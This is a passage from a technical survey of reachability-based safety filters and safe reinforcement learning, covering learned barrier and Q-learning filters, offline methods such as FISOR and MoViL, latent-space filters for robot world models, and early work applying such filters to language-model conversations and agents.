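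Every state in the safe set has a control that meets the condition, because the safest control gives a minimum score of exactly V. Any such control leads to a state with nonnegative value, where the same argument applies. The proof uses no gradient, so it holds even where V has kinks, and the filter needs no equations for the dynamics.

In practice, neural networks approximate Q, the controller and the disturbance. The controller and the disturbance train against each other, and the disturbance learns faster so that it stays close to the worst response. The filter may choose controls that this controller never would, so the researchers then train another disturbance network against many controllers saved from different training runs. At run time, this network supplies d, which avoids a search for the worst disturbance. The score comes from the second discounted update, so it can miss distant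 failures in the same way.

One test of the filter used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An opponent could push anywhere on its body with up to 50 newtons, and the robot failed if any monitored corner of its torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% with no filter, 38% with the switching rule and 100% with the learned barrier. The switching rule also made the robot chatter so much that it often made no real progress.

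The difference is large, but the test favoured the barrier. The filter predicted the push with the same network that produced it, and the switching rule had a threshold of zero, which left no margin for errors in the learned value. Fifty successes are also still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

### Telling recoverable from irrecoverable states

A filter can also use ordinary *Q-learning*, which estimates the sum of discounted rewards that follows each control. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) design a reward that gives positive values to safe states and negative values to *irrecoverable* states, from which failure is unavoidable.

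A fixed penalty for failure would not achieve this, because discounting shrinks it while the rewards for driving safely add up. Sue and colleagues therefore make the penalty grow with time. Each safe step earns between 0 and 1, depending on the distance to failure, so the discounted total is less than 1/(1 - γ). A failure at time step t costs

1 / (γᵗ(1 - γ)).

Even when discounted back to any earlier step, the penalty is at least 1/(1 - γ), which outweighs all the rewards before it, so the ideal threshold is zero. The filter executes the policy's control if that control's score is above the threshold, and otherwise executes the control with the highest score. Episodes must be limited in length because the penalty grows over time. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 at the start and about 2,000 after 300 steps.

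A score of 50 here is a sum of rewards rather than a distance, so it does not guarantee any particular margin. In practice, the networks have errors and the threshold has to be tuned. In a simulation with the same equations of motion as the vehicle, the learned safe set lay entirely within the true one even at a threshold of zero. For a simulated Dubins car whose shortest route led through an obstacle, a search over settings gave a threshold of about 67. With that threshold, every test episode was safe, and the average return of 7.1 was the highest among the methods that were always safe. The unconstrained policy averaged a return of 46.4 but was safe in only 2% of episodes. The same filter kept three other policies, including a random one, safe in every episode, and a fourth safe in 98.8% of episodes.

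The hardest test used a real silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. The researchers trained the filter in a simulator whose typical error was about 15°, half the 30° that the limb was allowed to bend. The limb stayed within the limit with the filter's threshold set to 90, which made the filter very conservative.

### Learning with the filter switched on

Oh and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper on safety filtering that a filter can keep correcting a policy during training without making the final policy worse. The best policy trained under a suitable filter, and then used with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never risks failure.

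The theorem assumes a *perfect filter*, which always executes a safe control and never changes a control that is already safe. Such a filter requires the exact largest safe set. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside that set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Let u_f be the control that the filter executes when the policy proposes u, and let J(x) be the highest expected sum of discounted rewards from state x. Then

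max over all u of [ r(x, u_f) + γ E J(x′) ] = max over u in U_safe(x) of [ r(x, u) + γ E J(x′) ].

The two sides are equal because u_f is always safe and the filter leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The left-hand side describes learning with the filter, and the right-hand side describes choosing directly among safe controls. Both updates are contractions, so repeating either one converges to the same J. The filtered environment is an ordinary learning problem with fixed rules, so a learning algorithm that converges on such problems converges here too, provided it still explores enough.

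A filter that uses a smaller invariant set still keeps the system safe, but the policy is then optimal only among policies that stay in that set. Barrier filters are not perfect in this sense either, because they change some safe controls. With κ = 1, the vehicle can't hold 10 m/s until the last moment, even if that is the fastest safe way to arrive.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car with at least 40 sensor readings. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. One filter used a learned value function. The other simulated the proposed control followed by a backup policy for up to 100 steps, and accepted the proposal only if the car came almost to a stop without failing. They trained each method five times per task.

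The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task. The filter that used the learned value allowed some, but fewer than with no filter. Final returns with a filter matched or exceeded those without one. In the circling task, the simulating filter also made learning much faster, probably because an unfiltered car learning to drive fast keeps hitting the wall, which ends its run.

These results fit the theorem but don't test it exactly, since neither filter was perfect. The violation counts also cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps of task training. Training the backup policy and its value function took two million steps and needed a simulator in which failure was harmless.

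### What the filter can cost the task

The theorem does not help a policy trained without the filter. If such a policy always drives straight towards its goal and a shed stands in the way, the filter stops the vehicle in front of the shed. The policy keeps outputting commands to drive forward, so the vehicle stays there. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can cause such deadlocks when safety and the task conflict strongly.

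Even without a deadlock, correcting each control separately can change the input more than necessary. Wabersich and colleagues compared several filters on a simulated pendulum whose desired input pushed at full strength in alternating directions for six seconds. They also computed an ideal filter, given the whole input in advance. It overrode the input for about the first 1.8 s, after which the pendulum could follow the input without further correction. Its total deviation from the desired input was far smaller than that of any practical filter, but a real filter rarely has access to the future input.

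Training with the filter can teach a policy to go around the shed, since waiting in front of it earns little reward, but it also makes it harder to assign credit to controls. Under the theorem's scheme, the learning program records the control that the policy proposed with the outcome of the control that the filter executed. For the vehicle at 10 m and 10 m/s, it therefore records that accelerating towards the wall leads to a safe stop. This is true while the filter is on, but every proposal in that state has the same outcome, so the data do not favor braking. If the program instead records the executed control, the data describe the vehicle correctly, but they no longer meet some learning algorithms' requirement that data come from the policy's own choices.

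A policy can therefore come to depend on its filter. Under the theorem, a policy that always proposes full acceleration at the boundary is as good as one that proposes full braking, but it crashes without the filter. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend using the policy and filter together, and their results do not show how the trained policies would behave alone. Making the reward depend on V gives the policy an incentive to avoid interventions. Hsu and colleagues report that when Akametalu and others did this, the filter intervened less often and learning improved.

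### Optimizing the task within the safe controls

Wang and colleagues reply to the charge of short-sightedness by including safety when they compute the best controller for the task. They first compute V and the set of safe controls. Then they solve a second Hamilton-Jacobi equation, in which W(x, t) is the lowest cost of completing the task from state x at time t:

∂W/∂t + min over u in U_safe(x, t) of [ ∇W · f(x, u) + r(x, u) ] = 0.

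Here r is the cost per second, and W equals a given final cost at the end time. The lowest cost is provably the same as in the original problem, where the controller has to keep the whole trajectory out of the failure set. That trajectory constraint is hard to handle directly, whereas dynamic programming can easily include a constraint on the control at each moment.

The test used a boat with two state variables, which had two seconds to get as close as possible to a goal without hitting obstacles. The comparison included a planner that samples many control sequences, run with and without a filter. Each method started from 100 random positions.

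| Method | Safe runs | Average extra cost in safe runs | Computation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and task together | 100% | none (reference) | 21 min |
| Sampling planner with filter | 100% | 23% | 3 s |
| Sampling planner alone | 19% | 15% | none |

The filtered planner was safe but had a noticeably higher cost. The filter does not explain all of the difference, since the planner's cost was already higher without the filter and it tended to get stuck behind obstacles. The experiment did not include a policy trained with the filter on. In theory, such a policy has the same aim as Wang and colleagues' controller, because both are meant to achieve the best performance possible with safe controls.

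The method still needs a grid, and it assumes that both V and W have gradients everywhere, which is rarely true. Each new task also requires solving the second equation again, whereas one filter works for any task as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

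## Training a policy with the safe and unsafe sets

Wang and colleagues' second Hamilton-Jacobi equation finds the best controller among the safe ones, but only on a grid. For larger systems, researchers use reinforcement learning to train a neural network towards the same goal. If training succeeds, the policy avoids failure by itself and a filter rarely needs to correct it. Training requires an objective that makes the policy respect the safe set, and an estimate of that set that is good enough to train on.

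### A budget for violations

Most work on safe reinforcement learning assigns a cost to every violation and sets a limit on the expected total. The policy should earn as much reward as it can without exceeding that limit. Researchers call this problem a *constrained Markov decision process*.

Suppose the cost budget is 1. One route to a goal earns 10 points but crosses the edge of a forbidden zone, at a cost of 0.8. Another earns 7 points and stays out of the zone. The budget permits both, so the best policy takes the 10-point route. A reachability constraint instead requires V^π(x) ≥ 0, where V^π(x) is the lowest margin that policy π ever reaches from state x. The margin is negative inside the zone, so only the 7-point route satisfies the constraint, however slight the other route's violation.

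A budget also limits only the average cost across runs. A crash that has a cost of 80 and happens in one run out of 100 gives the same expected cost as a violation with a cost of 0.8 in every run. Ganai and colleagues consider budgets insufficient for hard constraints such as avoiding collisions, and add that choosing a budget often takes a lot of tuning.

In theory, a budget of zero is equivalent to the reachability constraint. But costs are never negative, so the expected total is exactly 0 wherever the policy is safe, and a neural network's estimate is almost never exactly 0. V can be positive or negative, which leaves some room for error. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the difference on eight simulated robot tasks by using estimated costs instead of V to decide which states were safe. The estimated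 unsafe set became far too large, and the reward fell in every task. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data, the score for a car driving along a corridor fell from 0.73 to -0.33.

Programs usually enforce a cost budget with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, and λ rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Because the policy, the cost estimates and λ all change at once, training can become unstable. In some of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a smaller budget led to a higher final cost.

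### A separate objective for each set

No policy can satisfy V^π(x) ≥ 0 from a state in the unsafe set, so the policy needs another objective there. In 2022, Yu, Ma and others published *reachability-constrained reinforcement learning*, which divides the objective in two. With the signs converted, the policy maximises

R^π(x) where V(x) ≥ 0, subject to V^π(x) ≥ 0;
V^π(x) where V(x) < 0,

averaged over the starting states. R^π(x) is the expected sum of discounted rewards. A vehicle 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s may pursue its task as long as it remains able to stop. At 9 m it can no longer stop, so the reward drops out of the objective and the policy should brake fully, which gives the highest value still possible, -1.

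To enforce the constraint, the method trains a network that returns a separate λ for each state. Ideally, λ becomes small inside the safe set and large outside it.

Ganai and colleagues object that the worst violation is a weak training signal. If the policy learns to avoid a small violation but a larger one follows, V^π doesn't change. The policy may also fail to return to the safe set. Suppose a robot is in a zone where every step is a violation of size 1, and the only way out requires one violation of size 10. Minimising the worst violation keeps the robot in the zone forever.

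RESPO (2023) instead uses the discounted sum of violations, which is 1/(1 - γ) if the policy stays in the zone and 10 if it leaves, so the policy leaves if γ is above 0.9. The RESPO paper proves that, for deterministic dynamics, if any policy can reach the safe set, the optimal policy does so when γ is close enough to 1.

If the dynamics are random, RESPO blends the two objectives, weighting cost by the failure probability φ of the safest policy and reward by 1 − φ. In the earlier slope example, the vehicle at 12 m and 10 m/s has φ = 0.08, so cost gets a weight of 0.08 and reward a weight of 0.92.

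### Learning from recordings

Both methods learn by trial and error, which is dangerous outside a simulator. *Offline* reinforcement learning instead learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. FISOR, a method by Zheng and colleagues, applies the divided objective to such recordings and has three parts.

In the first part, FISOR learns the safe set with the second discounted update. V(x) should be the score of the best control, but the recordings contain only some controls. The network's scores for the others are unreliable, and taking the maximum would favor overestimates. FISOR therefore fits V(x) only to the scores of recorded controls, using *expectile regression*. In the standard setting, scores above the current estimate count nine times as much as scores below it, which pulls V(x) towards the score of the best recorded control.

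The fit still ends up below the best score, sometimes far below. FISOR's margin, with the sign converted, is 1 in states without a violation and -25 in states with one. Suppose half of the recorded controls in some state score 1 and the other half -25. The fit gives

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-25) = -1.6,

so the state counts as unsafe although half of the recorded controls were safe. The large negative margin also reduces the error from discounting. In the earlier chain with γ = 0.99, states would start to count as safe 325 steps before certain failure instead of 69. Both effects make the estimate more cautious.

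The second part estimates future rewards in a similar way, and the third trains the policy to imitate the recorded controls, each with its own weight. In a safe state, a control that takes the system out of the safe set gets a weight of zero, and the weight of every other control grows exponentially with its estimated advantage in reward. In an unsafe state, the weights depend only on safety. The program can learn the sets without using the policy, so a bad policy can't distort them.

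The policy is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a control in a series of small corrections. It can represent separate options, such as passing a tree on the left or on the right, whereas a policy that outputs a bell-shaped distribution may centre it between the two, on the tree. At run time, FISOR draws 16 controls and executes the one with the best safety score.

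The test covered 26 simulated tasks from DSRL, a standard benchmark: nine with robots from Safety-Gymnasium, eight with robots from Bullet-Safety-Gym, and nine with cars from MetaDrive. Of the seven methods compared, only FISOR kept its average cost within the limit in every task. Plain imitation exceeded the limit in all 26. Without the objective for unsafe states, FISOR exceeded the limit in five of six navigation tasks, and in one of them the cost rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit.

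Staying within the cost limit is a much weaker condition than staying in the safe set. In one task where a car pushes a box, FISOR met the limit of 10 with an average cost of 8.9 per episode. Each result rests on 60 episodes, so even a task with no violations is consistent, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 5% of episodes. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) state in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that the benchmark measures average cost, not whether every state is safe.

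The FOCAL method keeps FISOR's way of learning the sets but changes how the policy learns from them. FISOR's exponential weights amplify errors in the estimated advantage. If the estimate is too high by 2 and the scale factor is 1, a control gets 7.4 times the weight it should. FOCAL instead shifts each imitated control slightly, toward a higher reward score in safe states and a higher safety score in unsafe ones. It ignores transitions where the estimates for the state and the control conflict. Its policy needs only one pass through a network, so 1,000 steps of a walking task took 1.4 seconds, compared with 18 for FISOR.

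FOCAL's average cost was also within the limit in all 26 tasks, but not every run stayed within it. In one navigation task, its three training runs had a mean cost of 0.65 times the limit and a standard deviation of 1.10. Three values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation that large, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) labels states by what happened next in the recording. With the paper's settings and a cost of 1 per violation, a state is unsafe if a violation followed within 13 steps. The label describes what the recorded driver did rather than what the best controller could do. With steps of 0.1 s, the gentle driver who brakes at 2 m/s² from 11 m away at 10 m/s hits the wall 13 steps later, so the state is labeled "unsafe" although full braking would prevent the crash. A vehicle 75 m from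 the wall at 30 m/s is labeled "safe" even though it can no longer stop, because under full braking the crash is 36 steps away.

### Removing states one step at a time

A method from November 2026 avoids discounting altogether. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with K₀, the set of all states that are not failures, and repeatedly remove states:

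K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some control leads back into K_k.

K_k therefore contains the states from which a controller can avoid failure for k steps. The horizon grows with k, as it does in the grid solver, but each state now has only a yes-or-no label. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild continuity conditions, the states that are never removed form the largest safe set.

Their program, MoViL, trains one classifier per round. A recorded transition is labeled 1 if it involved no violation and ended in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the values from the first discounted update, these labels don't shrink towards zero over long horizons. A state stays in the set if the classifier estimates that at least 10% of the recorded controls there should be labeled 1, or if the recording continued safely from that state for k steps.

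With a 10% threshold, the result depends heavily on the data. Suppose only 5% of the recorded controls in some state brake hard enough. The classifier's estimate then falls below the threshold, so the method permanently removes the state and may also remove others whose only escape leads through it. A lower threshold would keep the state, but would also keep more states that the classifier wrongly rates above zero. For deterministic dynamics, Wang and Zhang prove that the method recovers any safe set in which the recorded controls keep the system with probability at least α. Their proof requires the threshold to be above the classifier's largest overestimate and no higher than α minus its largest underestimate.

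Choosing a different threshold cannot recover a manoeuvre that nobody recorded. If the recordings covered only the gentle driver, we could learn only that driver's safe set from them, and the same limitation applies to constraints learned from demonstrations.

In a test with a Dubins car and a round obstacle, MoViL labelled 0.4% of the unsafe states safe and 0.6% of the safe states unsafe. FISOR labelled none of the unsafe states safe but 5.5% of the safe states unsafe, as expected from its cautious fit. The data suited both methods because they included random steering over the car's whole range and many starts near the obstacle. Recordings of competent drivers would contain far less random steering and far fewer starts near obstacles.

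MoViL uses the learned set to check controls rather than to train the policy. The policy imitates the most rewarding fifth of the low-cost recordings, and a second classifier checks each control at run time. If a control fails the check, the program compares ten candidates and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if it also fails the check. Without the check, the average cost on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks came close to the limit, so the policy had not learned to be safe by itself.

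The next table shows the average total cost per episode, converted from multiples of each study's limit. Both studies include FISOR, but Wang and Zhang reran it.

| Method | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR, in the FOCAL study | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| FOCAL | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| FISOR, in the MoViL study | 0.43 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 3.8 |
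| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

MoViL has the best averages on these 17 tasks. But FISOR's cost is about three times as high in one study as in the other, so small differences between methods mean little. The MoViL study also leaves out Safety-Gymnasium, where FISOR's costs had been highest.

### When the set and the policy learn together

A policy that learns by trial and error can discover manoeuvres that no recording contains, but then its estimate of the safe set has to keep up with its behaviour. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, train a diffusion policy this way. Each correction moves the control u in a direction that depends on the learned sets:

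α ∇Q_r(x, u) if V(x) ≥ 0 and Q(x, u) ≥ 0;
β ∇Q(x, u) if V(x) < 0.

Q_r is the estimated future reward, and Q is the safety score with its sign converted. Both gradients are with respect to u, and α and β are positive constants. In a safe state, the policy therefore increases reward using only safe controls, and in an unsafe state it minimizes the violation. If the state is safe but the control isn't, the program adjusts the control to raise the safety score.

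They compared the method with others on two simulated robots that had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Each cost is the number of steps above the limit in a 1,000-step episode, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
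| Reachability-constrained learning | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| Budget of 25, ordinary policy | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| Budget of 25, diffusion policy | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |

RESPO trained for ten million steps and the others for one million. The high cost of reachability-constrained learning on HalfCheetah comes from two of the five runs, in which λ fell to about zero and the policy then broke the speed limit at almost every step. Its constraint is stricter than a budget, but the method did far worse here because the constraint works only if the program learns a suitable λ. Li and colleagues had to tune the method for a third of its usual training time, which may have contributed.

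The paper's own method has no λ, but an error in either the policy or the safe set can still cause an error in the other. To estimate V, the program scores one control from the current policy and seven random variations of it, and uses the best score. If none of the eight is safe, the program can classify a safe state as unsafe and train the policy to recover from a danger that doesn't exist. If the estimate is too high, it can train the policy to maximise reward in a state from which failure is unavoidable.

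In an experiment with a quadrotor with nine state variables, the average error at the end of a run was 1.79 when all eight candidate controls came directly from the policy, compared with 0.32 for the standard mixture. Li and colleagues explain that the policy's own controls cluster together and miss safe ones in between. With the standard mixture, 2.2% of 500 test episodes still contained a violation. Using 32 candidates instead of eight removed all violations but raised the final error to 0.45.

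Another weakness is that the objective changes abruptly at V = 0, so a small error in the estimated value during training can reverse what the policy learns near that boundary. Suppose a vehicle stands 5 cm from a loading dock, so its value is 0.05. If the estimate is 10 cm too low, the training program rewards the vehicle for moving away instead of for loading.

Li and colleagues prove that raising both thresholds from 0 to the safety score's largest error, ε, keeps every truly unsafe state and control out of the reward objective. However, they kept both thresholds at 0 in their experiments and don't know how large ε is for their networks. On HalfCheetah, they instead replaced every negative margin with -0.5, which clearly separates violations from safe states but makes all violations look equally severe.

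### Penalties that keep the optimal policy safe

The simplest way to discourage failure is to subtract a penalty p from the reward when it happens. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that for deterministic systems, any large enough finite penalty works. The policies that are optimal under the penalized reward are then safe from every state in the largest safe set, and also optimal for the original task among all safe policies.

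The vehicle shows why a finite penalty can work. Let the reward per step be between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99, steps of 0.1 s and a top speed of 30 m/s. Once the vehicle leaves the safe set, it hits the wall within 6 s, or 60 steps. Before that it can earn at most

1 + γ + ... + γ⁵⁹ ≈ 45 points.

Discounted over 60 steps, the penalty is worth about 0.55p. Staying safe earns at least 0, so leaving the safe set is never worthwhile if p is above 83. If the failure took 300 steps to happen, p would have to be about 1,900. The penalty therefore has to be large enough for the longest delay between leaving the safe set and failing, which is hard to know in advance.

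This approach doesn't require computing the safe set, but the guarantee applies only to the exact optimum. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause numerical problems and poor exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. The resulting value function also mixes reward with safety, so its values no longer give a safety margin in metres.

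### Demonstrations near the boundary

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the value function V to steer the expert towards dangerous states, which competent drivers rarely reach in demonstrations. It treats the learned policy's future mistakes as a disturbance and computes V for different disturbance bounds. While the expert drives, the program adds the disturbance that lowers V fastest, with a bound that changes randomly at every step. It records the control the expert chose, without the disturbance. In the vehicle example, the program would push the vehicle towards the wall and record how the expert brakes.

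The test used a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal between obstacles. The learned policies ran without a filter from 100 random starting states.

| Largest disturbance, as a share of full steering | Collision rate | Average task cost of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| 60% | 7% | 3,156 |

Stronger pushes made the policy safer but slightly worse at its task, because fewer of the demonstrations showed ordinary driving. The usual kinds of random noise did not improve safety, so the direction of the push matters. The strength of the pushes is limited, because even the expert may fail to recover from one that is too strong.

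The policy with the strongest pushes still collided in one run out of 14, and Ciftci and colleagues suggest adding a filter at run time. They also combined the pushes with DAgger, an established method in which the expert provides the right control for states the learned policy has reached. The combination was safer than DAgger alone and performed the task better than policies trained only with the pushes.

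## Safe sets over images and text

In the wall example, the state is two numbers and the margin is a distance. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has no such simple state or margin. A complete state would include the position of every sweet and every crease in the bag. Spilled sweets are easy to see in a photograph, but nobody can write down how far a half-tilted bag is from spilling.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* describes a filter for such tasks that uses neural networks for the state, the dynamics and the margin.

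### Learning the state, the dynamics and the margin

The method starts with a *world model*, which learns from recordings of the robot's camera images and actions. One part, the encoder, compresses the images into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*. The other part takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state z′. Labels mark which recorded images show a failure, and a classifier learns the margin ℓ(z) from them. Its training loss is

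max{ 0, δ - ℓ(z) } for a safe image,
max{ 0, δ + ℓ(z) } for a failure,

where δ is a positive constant. The loss is zero once every safe image scores at least δ and every failure at most -δ.

Reinforcement learning then estimates V(z) with the second discounted update, using transitions from the world model instead of the robot. This step causes no further spills, but the recordings must already contain some. In a test with a Dubins car, each simulated run started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 steps, to keep the predictions close to the data.

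That test compared a network that received an image and the car's heading with one that received the exact state. Measured against a grid solution, the image-based network labelled 0.3% of all states falsely safe and 2.1% falsely unsafe, while the exact-state network labelled 1.1% falsely safe and 0.8% falsely unsafe. Starting from 250 truly safe states, the image-based controller avoided the obstacle 240 times and the exact-state controller 246 times. Using images therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in this small problem, for which the researchers had 2,000 recordings of random steering.

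*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. A single photograph doesn't show speed, for example, so a parked vehicle and one that can no longer stop may have the same z. The filter must treat them alike, so it either restricts the parked vehicle or lets the moving one crash. World models therefore usually carry over information from earlier images.

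### Blocks that are about to fall

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a green block standing close between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so distance to the red blocks would have been the wrong margin.

In one unsafe run of 28 steps, the classifier's margin turned negative only at the last step, when the red blocks had fallen. V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. If this learned value is correct, the blocks could no longer be saved by then, like a vehicle too close to the wall to stop. The example does not include a search for another motion that might have saved them.

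The researchers then ran the arm with the blocks in 50 random starting positions. They also tested a filter that estimates the discounted risk of failure after each action and rejects actions whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen limit.

| Filter | Success without a fall | A red block fell | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
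| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |

The latent filter reduced the number of runs with a fallen block from 18 to 10. This is a useful improvement, but its size is uncertain with only 50 runs. Halving the risk filter's limit made it almost useless. The comparison includes only one threshold for the latent filter, so it doesn't show how sensitive that filter is to the choice of threshold.

The test with the bag of sweets used a real robot arm. One policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the bags similarly,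 while the world model had no training data on how the stiffer ones move.

### When the predicted future is wrong

Missing training data can make the filter label safe states unsafe or unsafe states safe. When the Dubins car's world model was trained without right turns, the filter labeled states unsafe if only a right turn could save the car, an error that only makes the filter too restrictive.

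Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of the dangerous kind of error. Their world model's training data had no recordings of a car entering one forbidden region. When they simulated a drive into it, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. V can then be positive where the car is about to fail. The learning program looks for actions with the highest value, so it tends to favour actions that these errors make look safe.

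Their method, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks learn separately to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little. The program computes w, the part of their disagreement that random variation in the data doesn't explain, and uses the margin

ℓ_new = min{ ℓ(z), κ(w₀ - w) },

where w₀ is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant. The rest of the reachability computation stays the same. The unsafe set therefore also includes familiar states from which every action eventually leads to a failure or to an unfamiliar prediction, and the filter can turn the robot back early. Huriot and colleagues' adaptive threshold, by contrast, reacts to prediction errors after they occur.

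To set w₀, the researchers hold back some recordings and use conformal prediction to find a limit that new runs of the same kind will rarely exceed. This keeps false alarms rare, but it can't guarantee that the filter detects dangerous predictions, because the recordings contain no examples of them. The filter's accuracy also depends heavily on the limit. In a Dubins car test without any recorded failures, the filter identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones at the calibrated limit, but only 43% of unsafe states with the limit 0.3 higher.

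UNISafe was also tested from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting all disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

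UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but it overrode the policy five times as often. Counting all the disagreement between the networks, including the part explained by random variation, lowered the failure rate slightly further but left over a quarter of the runs unfinished. A prediction can also be wrong in a familiar situation, where the networks may all make the same mistake.

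### Other robots and constraints in words

Each filter described so far works for one robot and one failure set. *CrossSafe* trains a single filter for several two-armed robots. The same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle but not another's, so *CrossSafe* gives the network a separate part of the latent state for each moving link. The network can then control arms with different numbers of joints.

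Across five simulated robots, the original controller hit an obstacle in 64.1% of runs. With the filter, collisions occurred in 39.8% of runs on robots from the training data and 49.8% on robots left out of it. The collision rate fell from 66.0% to 60.4% on one left-out robot, which had seven joints per arm instead of the training robots' six, but rose from 51.6% to 56.0% on another. With collisions in 40 to 50% of runs, the filter falls far short of keeping a robot in a safe set, though part of what it learns transfers to robots outside the training data.

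*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that takes a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" as input, so one network can represent a different value function for each sentence. In a simulated grasping task with camera images, collisions fell from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt the robot wiped away fell from 62% to 6%.

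To test whether the filter followed the sentence or avoided every object, the researchers steered the arm towards an object the sentence named or one it didn't. In the grasping task, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the difference shrank from 48 percentage points to 8.

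The margin in these experiments came from the simulator's exact distances. The researchers also tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could supply it instead. They showed eleven such models 250 images with violations and 250 without. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the harmless images but only 56.4% of the violations. Any violation the model misses is left out of the failure set, so V gives no warning of it.

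### A conversation as a game

A latent state can also represent a conversation. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests taking a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The suggestion is harmless in itself, but it leads to a failure a few steps later.

They model such exchanges as a game. The state z is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation. Its action a is the next word or sentence, or something it does online. The user's action h takes the place of the disturbance. The failure set contains the internal states in which the system assesses that the user may have suffered unacceptable harm, such as an injury or financial ruin. The value satisfies

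V(z) = max over a, min over h in H(z), of min{ ℓ(z), E V(z′) },

where H(z) is the set of actions that the designer considers possible for the user in that situation, and E averages over what the system observes next.

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem for a filter with a fallback policy and a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after each proposed action. If the monitor rates the starting state as safe, the filter keeps the conversation out of the failure set forever, whatever the user does within H(z). This holds only if the monitor's predictions are correct. The theorem also covers only harm reflected in the system's internal state, so it would not cover an insult whose effect on the user a chatbot never detects.

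The paper is a proposal and does not test such a filter. Two papers put parts of the idea into practice. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, steer a language model away from offensive text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, correct the actions of language-model agents that drive, shop or give advice.

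| | Karnik and Bansal | Pandya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | Numbers inside the language model after its latest token (a word or part of a word) | The situation in the simulator, which the guardrail knows from a text description |
| Action | A small change to those numbers | The agent's output, such as "steer left" |
| Dynamics | The language model's own text generation | A simulated car or online shop |
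| Failure set | Text that a classifier rates at least 50% likely to be offensive | A collision, leaving the road, or exceeding a budget |
| Margin | 0.5 minus the classifier's probability | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, or budget minus cart total |

### Steering away from offensive text

Karnik and Bansal train a small network to estimate V at each token. As long as V is above a threshold, the language model continues unchanged. Otherwise, their program tries random small changes to the model's internal numbers and applies the one with the highest V.

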